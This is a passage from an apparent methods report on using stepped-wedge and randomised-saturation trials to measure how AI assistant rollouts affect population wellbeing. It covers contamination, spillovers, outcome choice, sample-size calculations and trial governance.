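Towns on the waiting list are a clean comparison group only if their residents don't use an assistant yet, and few places now meet that condition. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, about one in seven people in the world, and OpenAI has several large rivals. Trialists call it contamination when people in waiting clusters use the intervention or a close substitute.

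Many Estonian students were already using AI tools before the country's national programme gave students a version of ChatGPT. In a 2024 survey of 15,631 students, 74.2% of lower-secondary and 90.2% of upper-secondary students said they used AI tools for learning, according to *Student engagement with AI tools in learning* (2025). The 91 schools had volunteered, so they may have been keener on technology than other schools. But if the upper-secondary figure is roughly right, a rollout could add at most about 10% of those students as new users. It could still change how often students use AI and for what, since many of the 90.2% may use it only occasionally.

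A Dutch stepped-wedge trial avoided the problem by running in a region where hardly any doctors already used the platform being tested. Sanavro, van der Worp and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of an interdisciplinary digital consultation platform on general practitioner referrals*, tested Prisma, an online platform where family doctors put anonymous cases to specialists. Sixty practices around Zwolle got access in four steps, 13 weeks apart. The researchers chose the area partly for its low use of Prisma. Although 66 of the 262 doctors had already registered, only four had been active in the months before the trial.

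Keeping the waiting clusters uncontaminated did not guarantee a large difference in use, though. Only 106 of the 262 doctors started using the platform, and uptake was so slow that the researchers added 13 weeks to the trial.

### How existing use dilutes the effect

The uptake contrast is the difference in use between clusters with access and clusters still waiting. If nobody's use affects anybody else,

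population effect = uptake contrast × average effect per additional user

Suppose 30% of people in waiting towns use an assistant, compared with 50% in towns with access, and each additional user's wellbeing changes by 0.10 SD. Access would then change a town's average wellbeing by 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 SD, compared with 0.05 SD if nobody in the waiting towns used an assistant. Because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, this contamination makes it 6.25 times as large.

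The contrast can also shrink during the trial. If use climbs by quarter 4 to 45% in waiting towns but only to 55% in towns with access, the contrast falls from 20 to 10 percentage points and the effect from 0.02 to 0.01 SD. An analyst might conclude that the benefit or harm was wearing off, when use in the waiting towns was catching up.

Researchers therefore have to ask people in both sets of towns about every assistant they use. The supplier's records would be misleading. If the trial's assistant is a new product, its logs show 0% use in waiting towns and perhaps 50% in the others, an apparent difference of 50 points. But if 30% of people in all the towns already used a rival, and those in the towns with the new product all switched to it, the true difference in assistant use is 20 points.

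Researchers can get a larger contrast by running the trial among people who rarely use assistants, such as care home residents, but they could then conclude little about teenagers or office workers. Training and reminders can also raise uptake in towns with access, but they become part of the intervention, and a training session may cheer people up by itself.

### Working back to the effect on users

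The diluted effect is the intention-to-treat effect, which is what a government needs. To estimate the assistant's effect on its users, researchers can divide the diluted effect by the increase in the share of people using it, as in the estimate of Universal Credit's effect per claimant. Dividing 0.02 SD by 0.20 gives 0.10 SD per additional user. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. The "instrument" is the lottery for start dates, which shifts use but doesn't depend on how anybody feels.

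In Microsoft's experiment with Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, a licence cut email time by an average of 1.3 hours a week across everyone given one, including those who didn't use Copilot (*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, 2025). A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found that 38% of workers with a licence used Copilot in an average week. Dividing 1.3 by 0.38 gives about 3.4 hours, close to the 3.6 hours reported for workers who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks.

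The division is valid only under some assumptions:

- The rollout changes use. If the contrast is close to zero, the estimate becomes wildly unstable.
- The rollout affects wellbeing only by turning non-users into users. Free subscriptions would probably break this rule, because they also upgrade people who already use the free version. If the upgrade changes those 30% of residents by 0.05 SD each, the town moves by 0.035 SD instead of 0.02, and dividing by 0.20 gives 0.175, far above the true 0.10.
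- Nobody reacts perversely, for example by giving up an assistant because the council has started to promote it.
- One person's use doesn't affect another person.

Even then, the estimate describes only the people whose use the rollout changed, not the 30% who would have used an assistant anyway or the 50% who never took it up. Existing users may benefit most, or may have been the loneliest to begin with. The deactivation experiment studied existing users and found that loneliness fell by 0.10 SD when they went without assistants. Its result could therefore differ from a town trial's without either being wrong.

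Comparing users with non-users, unlike dividing by the contrast, brings self-selection back. Sanavro and colleagues also ran a "per-protocol" analysis, which counted a practice as having Prisma only once one of its doctors had used it. Their outcome was the share of referrals to orthopaedic surgeons that led to further care or tests. Access raised this share by 4.4 percentage points when practices were analysed by their randomised dates (odds ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). The difference was only 2.2 points, and no longer significant, when they were analysed by actual use. The researchers suggest that practices that already referred well may have been less likely to take up the platform. The per-protocol analysis would have moved those practices into the comparison group and raised that group's share.

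The division also cannot establish an effect when the trial found none. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization inference for stepped-wedge designs with noncompliance*, reanalysed a trial in 11 American hospitals, which switched one by one to ordering a palliative care consultation by default for seriously ill older patients. Doctors could cancel the order. Consultations rose by 27 points, from 16.6% of patients to 43.9%, but the default had no significant effect on how long patients stayed in hospital. The original researchers nevertheless reported that the consultations themselves significantly shortened stays, using an instrumental-variable method that was not designed for stepped-wedge trials.

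Those two results are hard to reconcile, because a fraction is zero if its numerator is zero. Zhang and colleagues built a test that treats both questions consistently, and their confidence interval for the effect of a consultation included zero. In a trial of an assistant, dividing by 0.20 likewise stretches the whole confidence interval. An interval from −0.01 to 0.05 SD for the town becomes roughly −0.05 to 0.25 SD per additional user, which still includes zero.

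### What can still arrive in steps

Companies keep adding features to assistants, and they can introduce these in random order even where nearly everyone already has an assistant. Each rollout answers a different question:

| What arrives in steps | What waiting people have | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Paid subscription | Free version | Does better access improve people's lives? |
| Assistant built into phones or office software | Assistants they have to open themselves | Does having one always at hand matter? |
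| Memory or voice | Text chats that start afresh | Does a more companionable assistant replace people? |
| Break reminders | Same assistant without them | Does interrupting long sessions help? |
| New crisis safeguards | Existing safeguards | Do more people in danger get help? |
| Stricter settings for teenagers | Ordinary settings | Do the limits protect them? |
| Model with a different manner | Previous model | Does less flattery, for instance, change how people feel? |

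A company can switch on most of these features for particular accounts, so people who are waiting cannot just download them, though they may find something similar in a rival product. Researchers can also avoid much of the dilution by listing existing users before the lottery and surveying only them, but such a survey misses any effect on non-users.

Companies already stagger releases, but usually by price. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026) reports that at its September 2026 event, OpenAI opened Dots, a personal agent that runs continuously, to Pro and Business Premium subscribers first. People choose whether to pay for expensive plans, so the early group was self-selected. OpenAI could have avoided this by using a lottery among subscribers to decide who got access in the first few months.

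As with free national subscriptions, none of these contrasts measures the effect of AI assistants as a whole, because both groups have an assistant. Suppose that having any assistant lowers wellbeing by 0.10 SD and that adding memory lowers it by a further 0.02 SD. A trial of memory would find an effect of −0.02 SD, and the −0.10 SD would cancel out because it applies to both groups. Adding up the results from trials of every feature in the table would not recover the −0.10 SD either. A company could truthfully announce that its break reminders improve wellbeing while its product lowers wellbeing overall.

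### Effects on people who don't use the assistant

A spillover is an effect of some people's use on others. For example, a friend may get fewer calls because a user now asks an assistant instead. Hou, Muthusekaran and Man (2025), in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities. When a classmate asked a question, students often told them to ask AI, and some students felt isolated as the groups they relied on fell apart. Seventeen interviews without a comparison group can't show how common this is, but they suggest how a student could lose a study group because other people use AI.

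Other spillovers work through competition. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and half of them have an assistant that writes better applications. If 12% of those with the assistant and 8% of the others are hired, a trial that randomised individuals would correctly measure a gain of 4 percentage points. But that gain is an advantage over applicants without the assistant, so it disappears once everyone has one. Then 10% are hired, the same share as if nobody had an assistant.

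Norms may change only when most people around someone use an assistant. For example, a manager might lengthen patient lists once every doctor has a scribe. The Copilot experiment may have missed such changes. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* reports that workers spent less time on email, which they could change on their own, but their time in meetings, which they could change only with colleagues, did not differ significantly. Each worker had only a 50% chance of getting a licence, so the experiment could not show what happens when a whole office has one.

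Trials of individuals miss such effects, or mistake them for part of the effect on users. The choice of cluster determines which ones a trial can capture:

| Cluster | Spillovers it captures | Spillovers it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | None | Friends, family, colleagues, competitors |
| School | Classmates and teachers | Parents, friends at other schools |
| Workplace | Colleagues, managers' expectations | Families, staff of rival firms |
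| Town | Most of the above, if people live and work there | Distant friends, commuters, national employers |

Researchers can capture these effects within a cluster only if they survey everyone in it, or a random sample, including people who never use the assistant. According to *Practical inference for a complier average causal effect in cluster randomised trials*, the result then reflects the direct effect on people who receive the intervention, any indirect effects, and how well the organisers delivered it.

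With spillovers, dividing by the uptake contrast no longer gives the effect on users. Suppose the rollout raises uptake by 20 percentage points and each new user gains 0.10 SD, while the 50% of the town who don't use the assistant lose 0.02 SD each because their friends are busy with it. The town's average rises by 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01 SD. Dividing that by 0.20 gives 0.05 SD, half the true gain per new user.

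Larger clusters capture more of the spillover between people, but there are fewer of them (a country has fewer towns than schools), so the trial loses precision. People also cross the boundaries of any cluster. The Dutch researchers randomised whole practices partly because doctors pass on what they learn to colleagues. But locums, who can work in several practices, held 37% of the doctors' positions, and the researchers had to ask them to use Prisma only in practices where it had been introduced.

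The comparison is biased when the assistant also affects people in waiting towns. If access lowers wellbeing by 0.05 SD in one town and, through friendships, by 0.02 SD in a waiting town nearby, the estimated harm is only 0.03 SD. If people with access win jobs over applicants in waiting towns, those applicants' losses make the assistant look more helpful than it is.

A common remedy is the "fried egg" design, where researchers leave a buffer around each cluster and analyse only people in the middle. In *Embracing Spillover*, Watson, Hancock and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers using well-separated clusters have to assume the separation worked, because the trial's outcomes can't confirm it. For malaria, the distance mosquitoes fly is some guide to how wide the buffer should be. The assumption is weaker for an assistant, since a person's closest friend may live 500 km away.

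### Varying how many people get the assistant

Researchers can measure spillovers inside towns by randomising twice. The first lottery sets the share of each town's residents who will be offered the assistant, and the second selects those residents. Watson and colleagues call this randomised saturation.

Suppose the assistant raises a person's wellbeing by 0.10 SD when none of their friends has it. The benefit shrinks as more friends get it, because two friends who both have assistants stop asking each other for help. At a share x, people with the assistant gain 0.10 − 0.12x, and for simplicity everyone else is unaffected:

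| Share offered the assistant | People offered it (SD) | Everyone else (SD) | Town average (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | +0.07 | 0 | +0.0175 |
| 50% | +0.04 | 0 | +0.02 |
| 100% | −0.02 | – | −0.02 |

An individually randomized trial that offered the assistant to a quarter of residents would find a benefit of 0.07 SD, even though giving it to everybody does harm. Comparing towns where different shares of residents are offered the assistant reveals the decline. It also shows whether people without the assistant are doing worse than people in a town where nobody is offered it, which can't be learned from a single town. The design still assumes that spillovers stay within each town.

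If nobody wants to offer the assistant to a whole town before knowing whether it is safe, researchers can estimate the effect of a full rollout from a partial one. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) shows how to do this without data on who knows whom. Researchers offer the intervention to a growing random share of people, measure the average outcome at each stage, fit a curve to those averages, and extend it to 100%.

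The shape of the curve depends on how people's use interacts. If each person's use adds a separate effect, the average follows a straight line, and two measurements are enough. If the joint use of pairs matters, as in the example, the curve is a parabola and three measurements are needed. In general, the number of measurements needed is one more than the size of the largest group whose joint use matters.

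With surveys at 0%, 25% and 50%, the estimated effect of a full rollout is

2 × (average at 0%) − 8 × (average at 25%) + 6 × (average at 50%)

which gives 0 − 0.14 + 0.12 = −0.02, the correct answer, even though both partial rollouts looked beneficial.

The method is sensitive to small survey errors because the weights of −8 and 6 magnify them. If the survey at 25% were 0.005 SD too low, the estimate would be +0.02 instead of −0.02. If the rollout stopped at 20%, with surveys at 0%, 10% and 20%, the weight on the middle survey would be −80, and the same error would move the estimate by 0.40 SD.

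Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu (2024), in *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference*, reduce this problem by confining the rollout to part of the population. In one simulation, they could treat only 15% of people. They first selected 40% of the population and treated people only within that group, so 37.5% of the group was treated and they had to extend the curve less far. This adds some bias, because the estimate leaves out friendships between the selected group and everyone else. Selecting whole circles of friends leaves out fewer of these friendships. But friends tend to be alike, so the chosen circles may differ from the rest of the population, which makes the estimate noisier again.

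Both methods also assume that nothing else changes the outcome between stages. A seasonal dip of 0.005 SD would distort the estimate as much as the survey error above. Cortez and colleagues suggest subtracting the change among people who are never affected. For an assistant, that could mean keeping whole towns at 0%, as in a stepped-wedge trial, and subtracting their seasonal changes. Because the effects on wellbeing are probably small, randomly assigning different shares to different towns, with some at 100%, seems much safer than extrapolating from a small rollout.

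### Effects that reach every region at once

Comparing regions cannot detect an effect that is equally strong in all of them. Suppose wellbeing falls by 0.01 SD across the whole country each time another group of towns gets the assistant, perhaps because employers everywhere hire fewer people. After four steps, it has fallen by 0.04 SD in every town. The Hussey–Hughes model includes this fall in the period effects, as it would the effect of a bad winter. If access also lowers wellbeing by 0.05 SD within each town that gets it, the trial's estimate is −0.05 SD, while the full effect of the rollout is −0.09 SD.

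Watson and colleagues prove that adding towns or people to the trial, or changing the order of the steps, does not remove this problem. Researchers can recover the missing part only by assuming how wellbeing would have changed without the rollout. If they assume it would have stayed level when it would in fact have fallen by 0.04 SD, they will wrongly attribute that fall to the assistant. Stable wellbeing before the first step would make the assumption of a level trend more plausible but would not prove it, and the same is true of stable wellbeing before a company's launch.

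Comparing whole countries would capture effects on a national job market, but it requires assuming that wellbeing in those countries would have followed parallel trends without the assistant. It would still miss effects that cross borders, such as those of AI-written posts that people read in every country.

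## Which wellbeing outcomes should be measured, and how large must the trial be?

The main outcome of a population trial has to be something researchers can measure in the same way for everyone, including people who are still waiting for the assistant and people who will never use it. It should also be able to change within the year or two that a trial lasts. Several questionnaires and health records meet both conditions, but each one misses somebody:

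| Outcome | What it measures | How fast it can move | Who or what it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | One overall judgment of life, 0 to 10 | Probably months | People who don't answer surveys |
| WHO-5 | Five positive feelings over the past two weeks, 0 to 100 | Weeks | Non-respondents; specific symptoms |
| PHQ-9 and GAD-7 | Symptoms of depression (0 to 27) and anxiety (0 to 21) over the past two weeks | Weeks | Non-respondents; benefits to people with few symptoms |
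| UCLA loneliness scale | How often people feel isolated or lack company | Weeks to months | Non-respondents; people who see less of others but don't mind |
| Prescriptions | Treatment for depression or anxiety | Months | People who never see a doctor |
| Emergency visits | Crises that reach a hospital | Days | Crises at home |
| Suicide | Deaths | Days, though official records can take much longer | All distress that does not end in death |

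### Choosing a questionnaire

OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), a guide for national statistical offices, recommends the life satisfaction question if a survey has room for only one. Respondents say how satisfied they are with life as a whole "these days", which calls for a considered judgment rather than their current mood. The question is therefore a good measure of lasting effects, but it might miss a change in mood that fades within weeks.

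The WHO-5 measures how often people have felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily life. Scores can rise quickly even when the intervention is no better than the alternative it is compared with. *An Automated Conversational Agent Self-Help Program* (Foran, 2024) randomly assigned 1,345 American adults to a self-help chatbot or to a choice of wellness websites. After about a month, WHO-5 scores had risen by 0.26 SD in the chatbot group and 0.24 SD in the website group, which was not a significant difference. The chatbot and the websites may both have helped, or people may have signed up when they felt unusually low and then recovered.

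The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 are better suited to detecting harm than benefit in the general population. Most people have few symptoms, so their scores can rise a lot but hardly fall. The ninth question of the PHQ-9 is about thoughts of death or self-harm, so researchers who send the questionnaire to tens of thousands of people need a plan for responding to worrying answers. The OECD recommends the PHQ-8, which omits that question, together with the GAD-7. For short surveys it suggests the PHQ-4, which has two questions on depression and two on anxiety.

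Loneliness is worth measuring because it was the outcome that changed when people gave up assistants for two weeks, while broader wellbeing did not change significantly. The full UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 questions, and a shorter version has three.

Life satisfaction seems the best main outcome because it can reflect benefits and harms of any kind, and many governments already measure it. Loneliness could be a second main outcome, with the WHO-5 and PHQ-4 as secondary ones. Adding main outcomes requires a larger trial, because researchers usually split the 5% allowance for false positives between them. To keep the same chance of detecting an effect on each, a trial with two main outcomes needs about 21% more regions than a trial with one, and a trial with four needs about 42% more.

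Survey method and question order can also affect wellbeing scores. According to OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), people report higher wellbeing by phone than in person, and most studies find lower scores online. If a trial moved each region's survey online when the assistant arrived, the change of method could lower scores and be mistaken for harm from the assistant. The same guide advises putting wellbeing questions near the start of a survey. Questions about AI should therefore come at the end, so that they don't influence how people rate their lives.

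### Why records and chat logs are not enough

Health records can cover almost everyone in a region without a questionnaire, but they depend on whether people seek care as well as on how ill they are. If an assistant persuaded depressed people to see a doctor, antidepressant prescriptions would rise even though nobody had become more depressed. If people asked the assistant for advice instead of seeing a doctor, prescriptions would fall, which could look like a benefit. Emergency visits have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Records are therefore most useful alongside a survey. If prescriptions and surveyed depression scores both rise, harm is a more likely explanation than a change in who seeks help.

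Signals from chat logs, such as the number of conversations about loneliness or self-harm, can't be the main outcome, because people without access produce no logs. Suppose 200 people in a town are in serious distress each week, both before and after the assistant arrives, and 80 of them mention it to the assistant. The count in the logs rises from 0 to 80, although the number of people in distress hasn't changed.

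Logs are still a poor main outcome in a trial where both groups already have an assistant. For instance, a memory feature might encourage people to confide more, which would increase the number of sad conversations without making anyone sadder.

### How a rollout can change who answers

An assistant can also alter survey results by changing who responds. Suppose 60% of residents are fairly content and average 7.5 on life satisfaction, while the other 40% average 6.0. If half of each group answers the survey, the average is 6.90, which matches the true population average. Suppose the assistant then has no effect on how anyone feels, but content residents are pleased with the free subscription, so 56% of them respond instead of 50%. The survey average rises to 6.94. With an SD of 2 points, that is a false benefit of 0.02 SD, as large as the effect the trial may be designed to detect.

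Longer questionnaires can leave more people without a score. *This is the place* (Marquez, Humphrey and colleagues, 2023) reports that, of 35,902 adolescents surveyed in Greater Manchester, 9.7% had no life satisfaction score and 12.3% had no score on a ten-question scale of emotional difficulties. The WHO-5 is also prone to missing scores, because under the OECD's scoring rules a person who skips one of the five questions gets no score.

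Some residents might let the assistant fill in an online survey for them. The OECD advises against accepting one household member's answers about another's wellbeing, and the assistant's answers seem no better.

The best protection is a survey with no visible connection to the trial, such as a national statistical office's regular one. Researchers should also compare regions with and without access on response rates and on respondents' age, sex and earlier health records. If response rates differ by six percentage points, a result of 0.02 SD is weak evidence of an effect. Similar rates are reassuring but not conclusive, because in one group of regions contented people may be more likely to respond and unhappy people less likely.

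### Calculating the precision of a trial

Hussey and Hughes derived a formula for the variance of the estimated effect, which is the square of its standard error:

variance = I·s²(s² + T·t²) / [(I·U − W)·s² + (U² + I·T·U − T·W − I·V)·t²]

I is the number of regions and T is the number of periods. The term t² is the variance of the lasting differences between regions, and s² is the variance of a region's surveyed average in one period around its usual level, after removing changes that all regions share.

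U, W and V depend only on the grid. Suppose 24 regions get an assistant in six steps, four at a time, with a survey in each of seven periods. The number of regions with access is then 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24.

- U is the number of cells in the grid with access, which is 0 + 4 + 8 + 12 + 16 + 20 + 24 = 84.
- For W, square the number of regions with access in each period and add up the results: 0 + 16 + 64 + 144 + 256 + 400 + 576 = 1,456.
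- For V, square the number of periods for which each region has access and add up the results. Four regions have access for six periods, four for five, and so on: 4 × (36 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1) = 364.

With these values, the formula becomes

variance = 24·s²(s² + 7t²) / (560·s² + 2,240·t²)

Suppose researchers survey a fresh sample of 500 people per region in each period, or 84,000 responses in total. We set the total variance of people's scores to 1 so that results are in SD. With an ICC of 0.01, t² is 0.01 and the sampling variance, s², is 0.99/500 = 0.00198. The estimated effect then has a variance of 0.000145 and a standard error of 0.012 SD.

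The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a trial has a stated chance of detecting, usually 80%. It is 2.80 times the standard error (1.96 for the usual 5% significance test plus 0.84 for the 80% chance), which gives 0.034 SD here.

This calculation assumes that the differences between regions never change, but a flood or a factory closure can make one region unhappier for a few months. The cluster autocorrelation (CAC) measures how stable the differences are. It is the correlation between a region's true average in one period and in another, after removing changes that all regions share, and it equals 1 if the differences never change. With a CAC of 0.8, only 80% of the variance between regions is lasting, so t² falls to 0.008. The other 0.002 is added to the sampling error, which raises s² to 0.00398. The standard error rises to 0.017 SD and the minimum detectable effect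 to 0.047 SD.

Surveying more people reduces sampling error but not local fluctuations. With unlimited respondents in the same 24 regions, s² would still be 0.002 and the minimum detectable effect would be 0.034 SD.

### Detecting an effect of 0.02 SD

A realistic population effect could be as small as 0.02 SD, for example if the rollout raises use by 20 percentage points and changes each additional user's wellbeing by 0.10 SD. On the life satisfaction scale, that is about 0.04 points, equivalent to one resident in 25 moving by a full point. With a CAC of 0.8, the 24-region trial would have a 22% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

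By the inverse-square rule, reducing the detectable effect from 0.047 to 0.02 SD takes about 5.6 times as many regions, for a total of about 135 regions and 470,000 responses. This still assumes a constant effect, and an exposure-time model commonly requires a trial 1.5 to 3 times as large, which would mean about 200 to 400 regions.

Researchers can save responses by surveying fewer people in more regions. These figures are for an effect of 0.02 SD, an ICC of 0.01 and a CAC of 0.8:

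| People surveyed per region in each period | Regions needed | Total responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 372 | 260,000 |
| 500 | 134 | 470,000 |
| 2,000 | 86 | 1.2 million |
| Unlimited | 69 | – |

Few countries have 372 regions in which to introduce an assistant, so researchers would have to use towns or districts, where spillovers between clusters are harder to avoid.

Surveying the same people each time would also help. If each person's answers correlate at 0.6 from one period to the next within a region, about 96 regions would be enough, with 48,000 people answering seven times each. That assumes nobody drops out. *Sample size calculation for a stepped wedge trial* (Baio, Copas and colleagues, 2015) mentions a review of 38 stepped-wedge studies, only nine of which allowed for dropout in their sample size calculations.

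Increasing the difference in uptake between regions with and without the rollout would do the most to reduce the number of regions needed. If the rollout raised use by 50 percentage points instead of 20, the same effect per user would change a region's average by 0.05 SD, and 22 regions would be enough. Researchers should therefore measure existing use before they choose the regions.

### How similar are people in the same region?

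The ICC of 0.01 is an assumption, but published surveys suggest it is about right for regions. Across Europe, regions account for about 1% of the variance in how people rate their own health (*Is a Decentralised Health Policy Associated With Better Self-rated Health*).

For smaller areas, *How happy are your neighbours?* (Helliwell, Shiplett and Barrington-Leigh, 2019) combined more than 500,000 Canadian survey responses to compare life satisfaction in 1,216 communities. Community averages had a standard deviation of 0.22 points, while individual scores within a community had a standard deviation of 1.66. After subtracting the sampling error in the averages, these figures imply an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about 0.015. In Greater Manchester, neighbourhoods accounted for 0.6% of the variance in adolescents' life satisfaction and 1.2% in their emotional difficulties.

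Schools usually differ somewhat more. *Student- and School-Level Factors Associated With Mental Health and Well-Being* reports ICCs of 0.018 to 0.022 for wellbeing in 84 UK schools, and the *Annual Research Review* reports around 2% for depressive mood. But *Mental health and loneliness in Scottish schools* found that 8.2% of the variation in mental health was between schools, so researchers shouldn't assume a low value.

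The next table shows what these values would mean for a trial with 500 people per cluster in each period and a CAC of 0.8:

| Source of the ICC | ICC | Minimum detectable effect with 24 clusters (SD) | Clusters needed to detect 0.02 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Manchester neighbourhoods, life satisfaction | 0.006 | 0.042 | 106 |
| Worked example | 0.010 | 0.047 | 134 |
| Canadian communities, life satisfaction | 0.015 | 0.053 | 169 |
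| UK schools, wellbeing | 0.020 | 0.058 | 203 |
| Scottish schools, mental health | 0.082 | 0.102 | 627 |

Many schools could not supply 500 pupils. With 100 pupils per school and an ICC of 0.02, a trial would need about 450 schools and 315,000 responses.

The ICC matters this much only because the CAC is below 1. With a CAC of exactly 1, the minimum detectable effect with 24 clusters is 0.033 or 0.034 SD in every row. That explains why Baio and colleagues found stepped-wedge trials relatively insensitive to the ICC, and why Hemming, Lilford and Girling (2014), in *Stepped-wedge cluster randomised controlled trials*, found designs where a higher ICC increased power. Both used models in which differences between clusters last for the whole trial. Comparing each cluster with its own past removes these lasting differences, but not a region's temporary ups and downs.

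The CAC is the more uncertain number. Korevaar, Kasza and colleagues, in *Intra-cluster correlations from the CLustered OUtcome Dataset (CLOUD) bank*, estimated it for 44 outcomes from 29 datasets. Under the kind of model used here, the median was 0.64, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.18 to 0.89. The typical study surveyed only 24 people per cluster in each period, and studies with more people tended to have values closer to 1, so 0.8 is a reasonable guess for regions with 500 respondents. The trial would need 134 regions if the CAC were 0.8, 182 if it were 0.64, and 86 if it were 0.95.

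Planners can also make a trial too small by leaving out the period effects. In the worked example, a calculation without them would give 58 regions, less than half the number needed. Baio and colleagues warn that this mistake grossly overstates a trial's power.

### What national surveys could supply

Researchers may not need to collect all these responses themselves. By 2023, nearly 90% of OECD countries asked about life satisfaction in nationally representative household surveys, and over 80% did so every year. The OECD recommends at least 2,000 respondents and ideally 5,000 or more.

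If a country surveyed 5,000 people every quarter, spread evenly across 24 regions, the minimum detectable effect would be 0.061 SD. That is not much worse than the 0.047 SD from 12,000 people per quarter, and the trial would cost far less. But most countries run the survey once a year, so seven periods would take more than six years, and the assistant would change a lot in that time. A government could pay for extra rounds, or for more respondents in the regions that take part.

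A trial with a larger survey programme, such as Canada's, could detect smaller effects. Helliwell and colleagues used six years of Canadian survey responses, or roughly 21,000 per quarter. If the government introduced an assistant to all 1,216 communities in random order and surveyed people at that rate for seven quarters, it would collect about 146,000 responses. With an ICC of 0.015 and a CAC of 0.8, the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.023 SD, although each community would supply only about 17 responses per quarter.

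That estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that interviews are spread evenly over places and seasons, and that wellbeing in neighbouring communities doesn't rise and fall together from quarter to quarter. Many of the communities are also parts of the same city, so spillovers between them would be common. Still, the estimate suggests that access to small clusters is more valuable than a very large new survey.

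Existing surveys also leave some people out. The larger of the two Canadian surveys covers over 97% of the population aged 12 and over, but excludes people living in prisons and assisted living facilities, and on military bases and reserves. Researchers studying how assistants affect isolated older people would have to survey assisted living facilities separately.

Before the trial begins, researchers can estimate the ICC and CAC directly from a few years of regional averages in past survey data. They can also randomly assign imaginary start dates to the regions, analyse the old data as if an assistant had arrived on those dates, and repeat this thousands of times. Since no assistant arrived, the spread of the estimates shows how precise a real trial would be in that country.

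### Rare and severe harms

Surveys usually record too few cases of a rare outcome to be useful. Hussey and Hughes wrote their model for a trial in Washington State, where about 79 in every 100,000 women aged 10 to 44 caught gonorrhoea each year. If the researchers had followed 100 women per county for each half-year period, they would have expected about five infections in the whole trial. They planned instead to count infections reported among all women in each county.

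Suicide is rarer still. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If researchers followed the 12,000 people from one round of the 24-region survey for seven quarters, they would expect about two deaths, far too few to compare regions.

For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of person-years needed in each group is

7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the annual rates and 7.85 is the square of 2.80. (One person-year is one person observed for one year.) To detect a 10% rise, from 10 to 11 deaths per 100,000, researchers would need 16.5 million person-years in each group, or 33 million in total.

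A stepped-wedge trial on the grid above would need about 1.8 to 3.2 times as many person-years, or 60 to 105 million, because it also has to estimate the period effects and the lasting differences between regions. A country of 60 million people would supply 105 million over seven quarters, so a trial would need the death records of an entire large country. It would need even more person-years if suicide rates also rose and fell locally.

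A 10% rise in suicide across the population would also be a very large effect. If the rollout raises use by only 20 percentage points, suicide risk would have to rise by 50% among the additional users to produce it. A 10% rise among them would increase the population rate from 10 to 10.2 per 100,000. Even the simple comparison would need almost 800 million person-years to detect that increase, so no national trial could detect such a harm.

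More common crises are easier to study. If 200 in every 100,000 people go to an emergency department after self-harm each year, a stepped-wedge trial would need roughly 3 to 5 million person-years to detect a 10% rise. Twenty-four regions with 125,000 people each could provide 5 million person-years in seven quarters. If visits rose, researchers would have to check that the assistant hadn't just made people more willing to go to hospital.

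The trial's average could also hide serious harm to a small group. If the 24-region trial estimated an effect of zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.033 to 0.033 SD. That would be compatible with 3% of residents losing 1 SD each, which is 30,000 people in a region of a million. Even a perfectly precise estimate of zero could hide harm. If 20% of residents gained 0.10 SD and 1% lost 2 SD, the average would not change.

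Researchers can look for such harm by reporting the share of people with very low scores as well as the average. The OECD counts a life satisfaction score of 4 or below as low. If 10% of residents score that low and the ICC is the same as for the average, the 24-region trial could detect a change of about 1.4 percentage points in that share. It would miss harm to a smaller share of residents, or to people who became much unhappier without falling to 4.

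Analysing a vulnerable group separately helps if the group is large enough. If 5% of residents had a history of depression before the lottery, the survey would include only 25 of them per region in each period, and the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.14 SD. Deliberately inviting more of them, to reach 200 per region in each period, would lower it to about 0.06 SD.

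## Who could run such a trial, is it ethical, and when is another design better?

No single organisation controls everything a population trial needs. An AI company decides when a product becomes available, which accounts get it and which version they use, and it keeps the usage logs. Governments and school authorities decide who gets publicly funded licences, and they hold health records and run national surveys. Academic researchers control neither the rollout nor the data.

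A workable arrangement would keep anyone with a stake in the result from making decisions that could bias it. A ministry that already plans to buy licences could commit to a set of start dates, and someone outside the project could then randomise the order in which groups start. *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Guided Intervention (MINDxYOU) for Reducing Stress* (López-del-Hoyo, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2025) reports a stepped-wedge trial with 357 Spanish health workers. An external researcher there assigned six clusters to three start dates, on condition that each date included both regions and two types of workplace.

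Researchers would register the main outcome and the analysis before the first step. A national statistical office would survey residents, and the company would supply only user counts and the date each version reached each region. The contract would let the company correct factual errors in the draft report but not delay or block it.

A company that evaluates its own product can bias the result without falsifying anything. It could choose an outcome it expects to improve, such as satisfaction, publish only the trials that went well, or change the product during the trial. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* cites Meta's collaboration on the 2020 US election as an example of how undisclosed changes to an algorithm can bias research that depends on a platform. Researchers still need the company's engineers, because nobody else knows exactly what changed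 and when.

### What EU law lets researchers see

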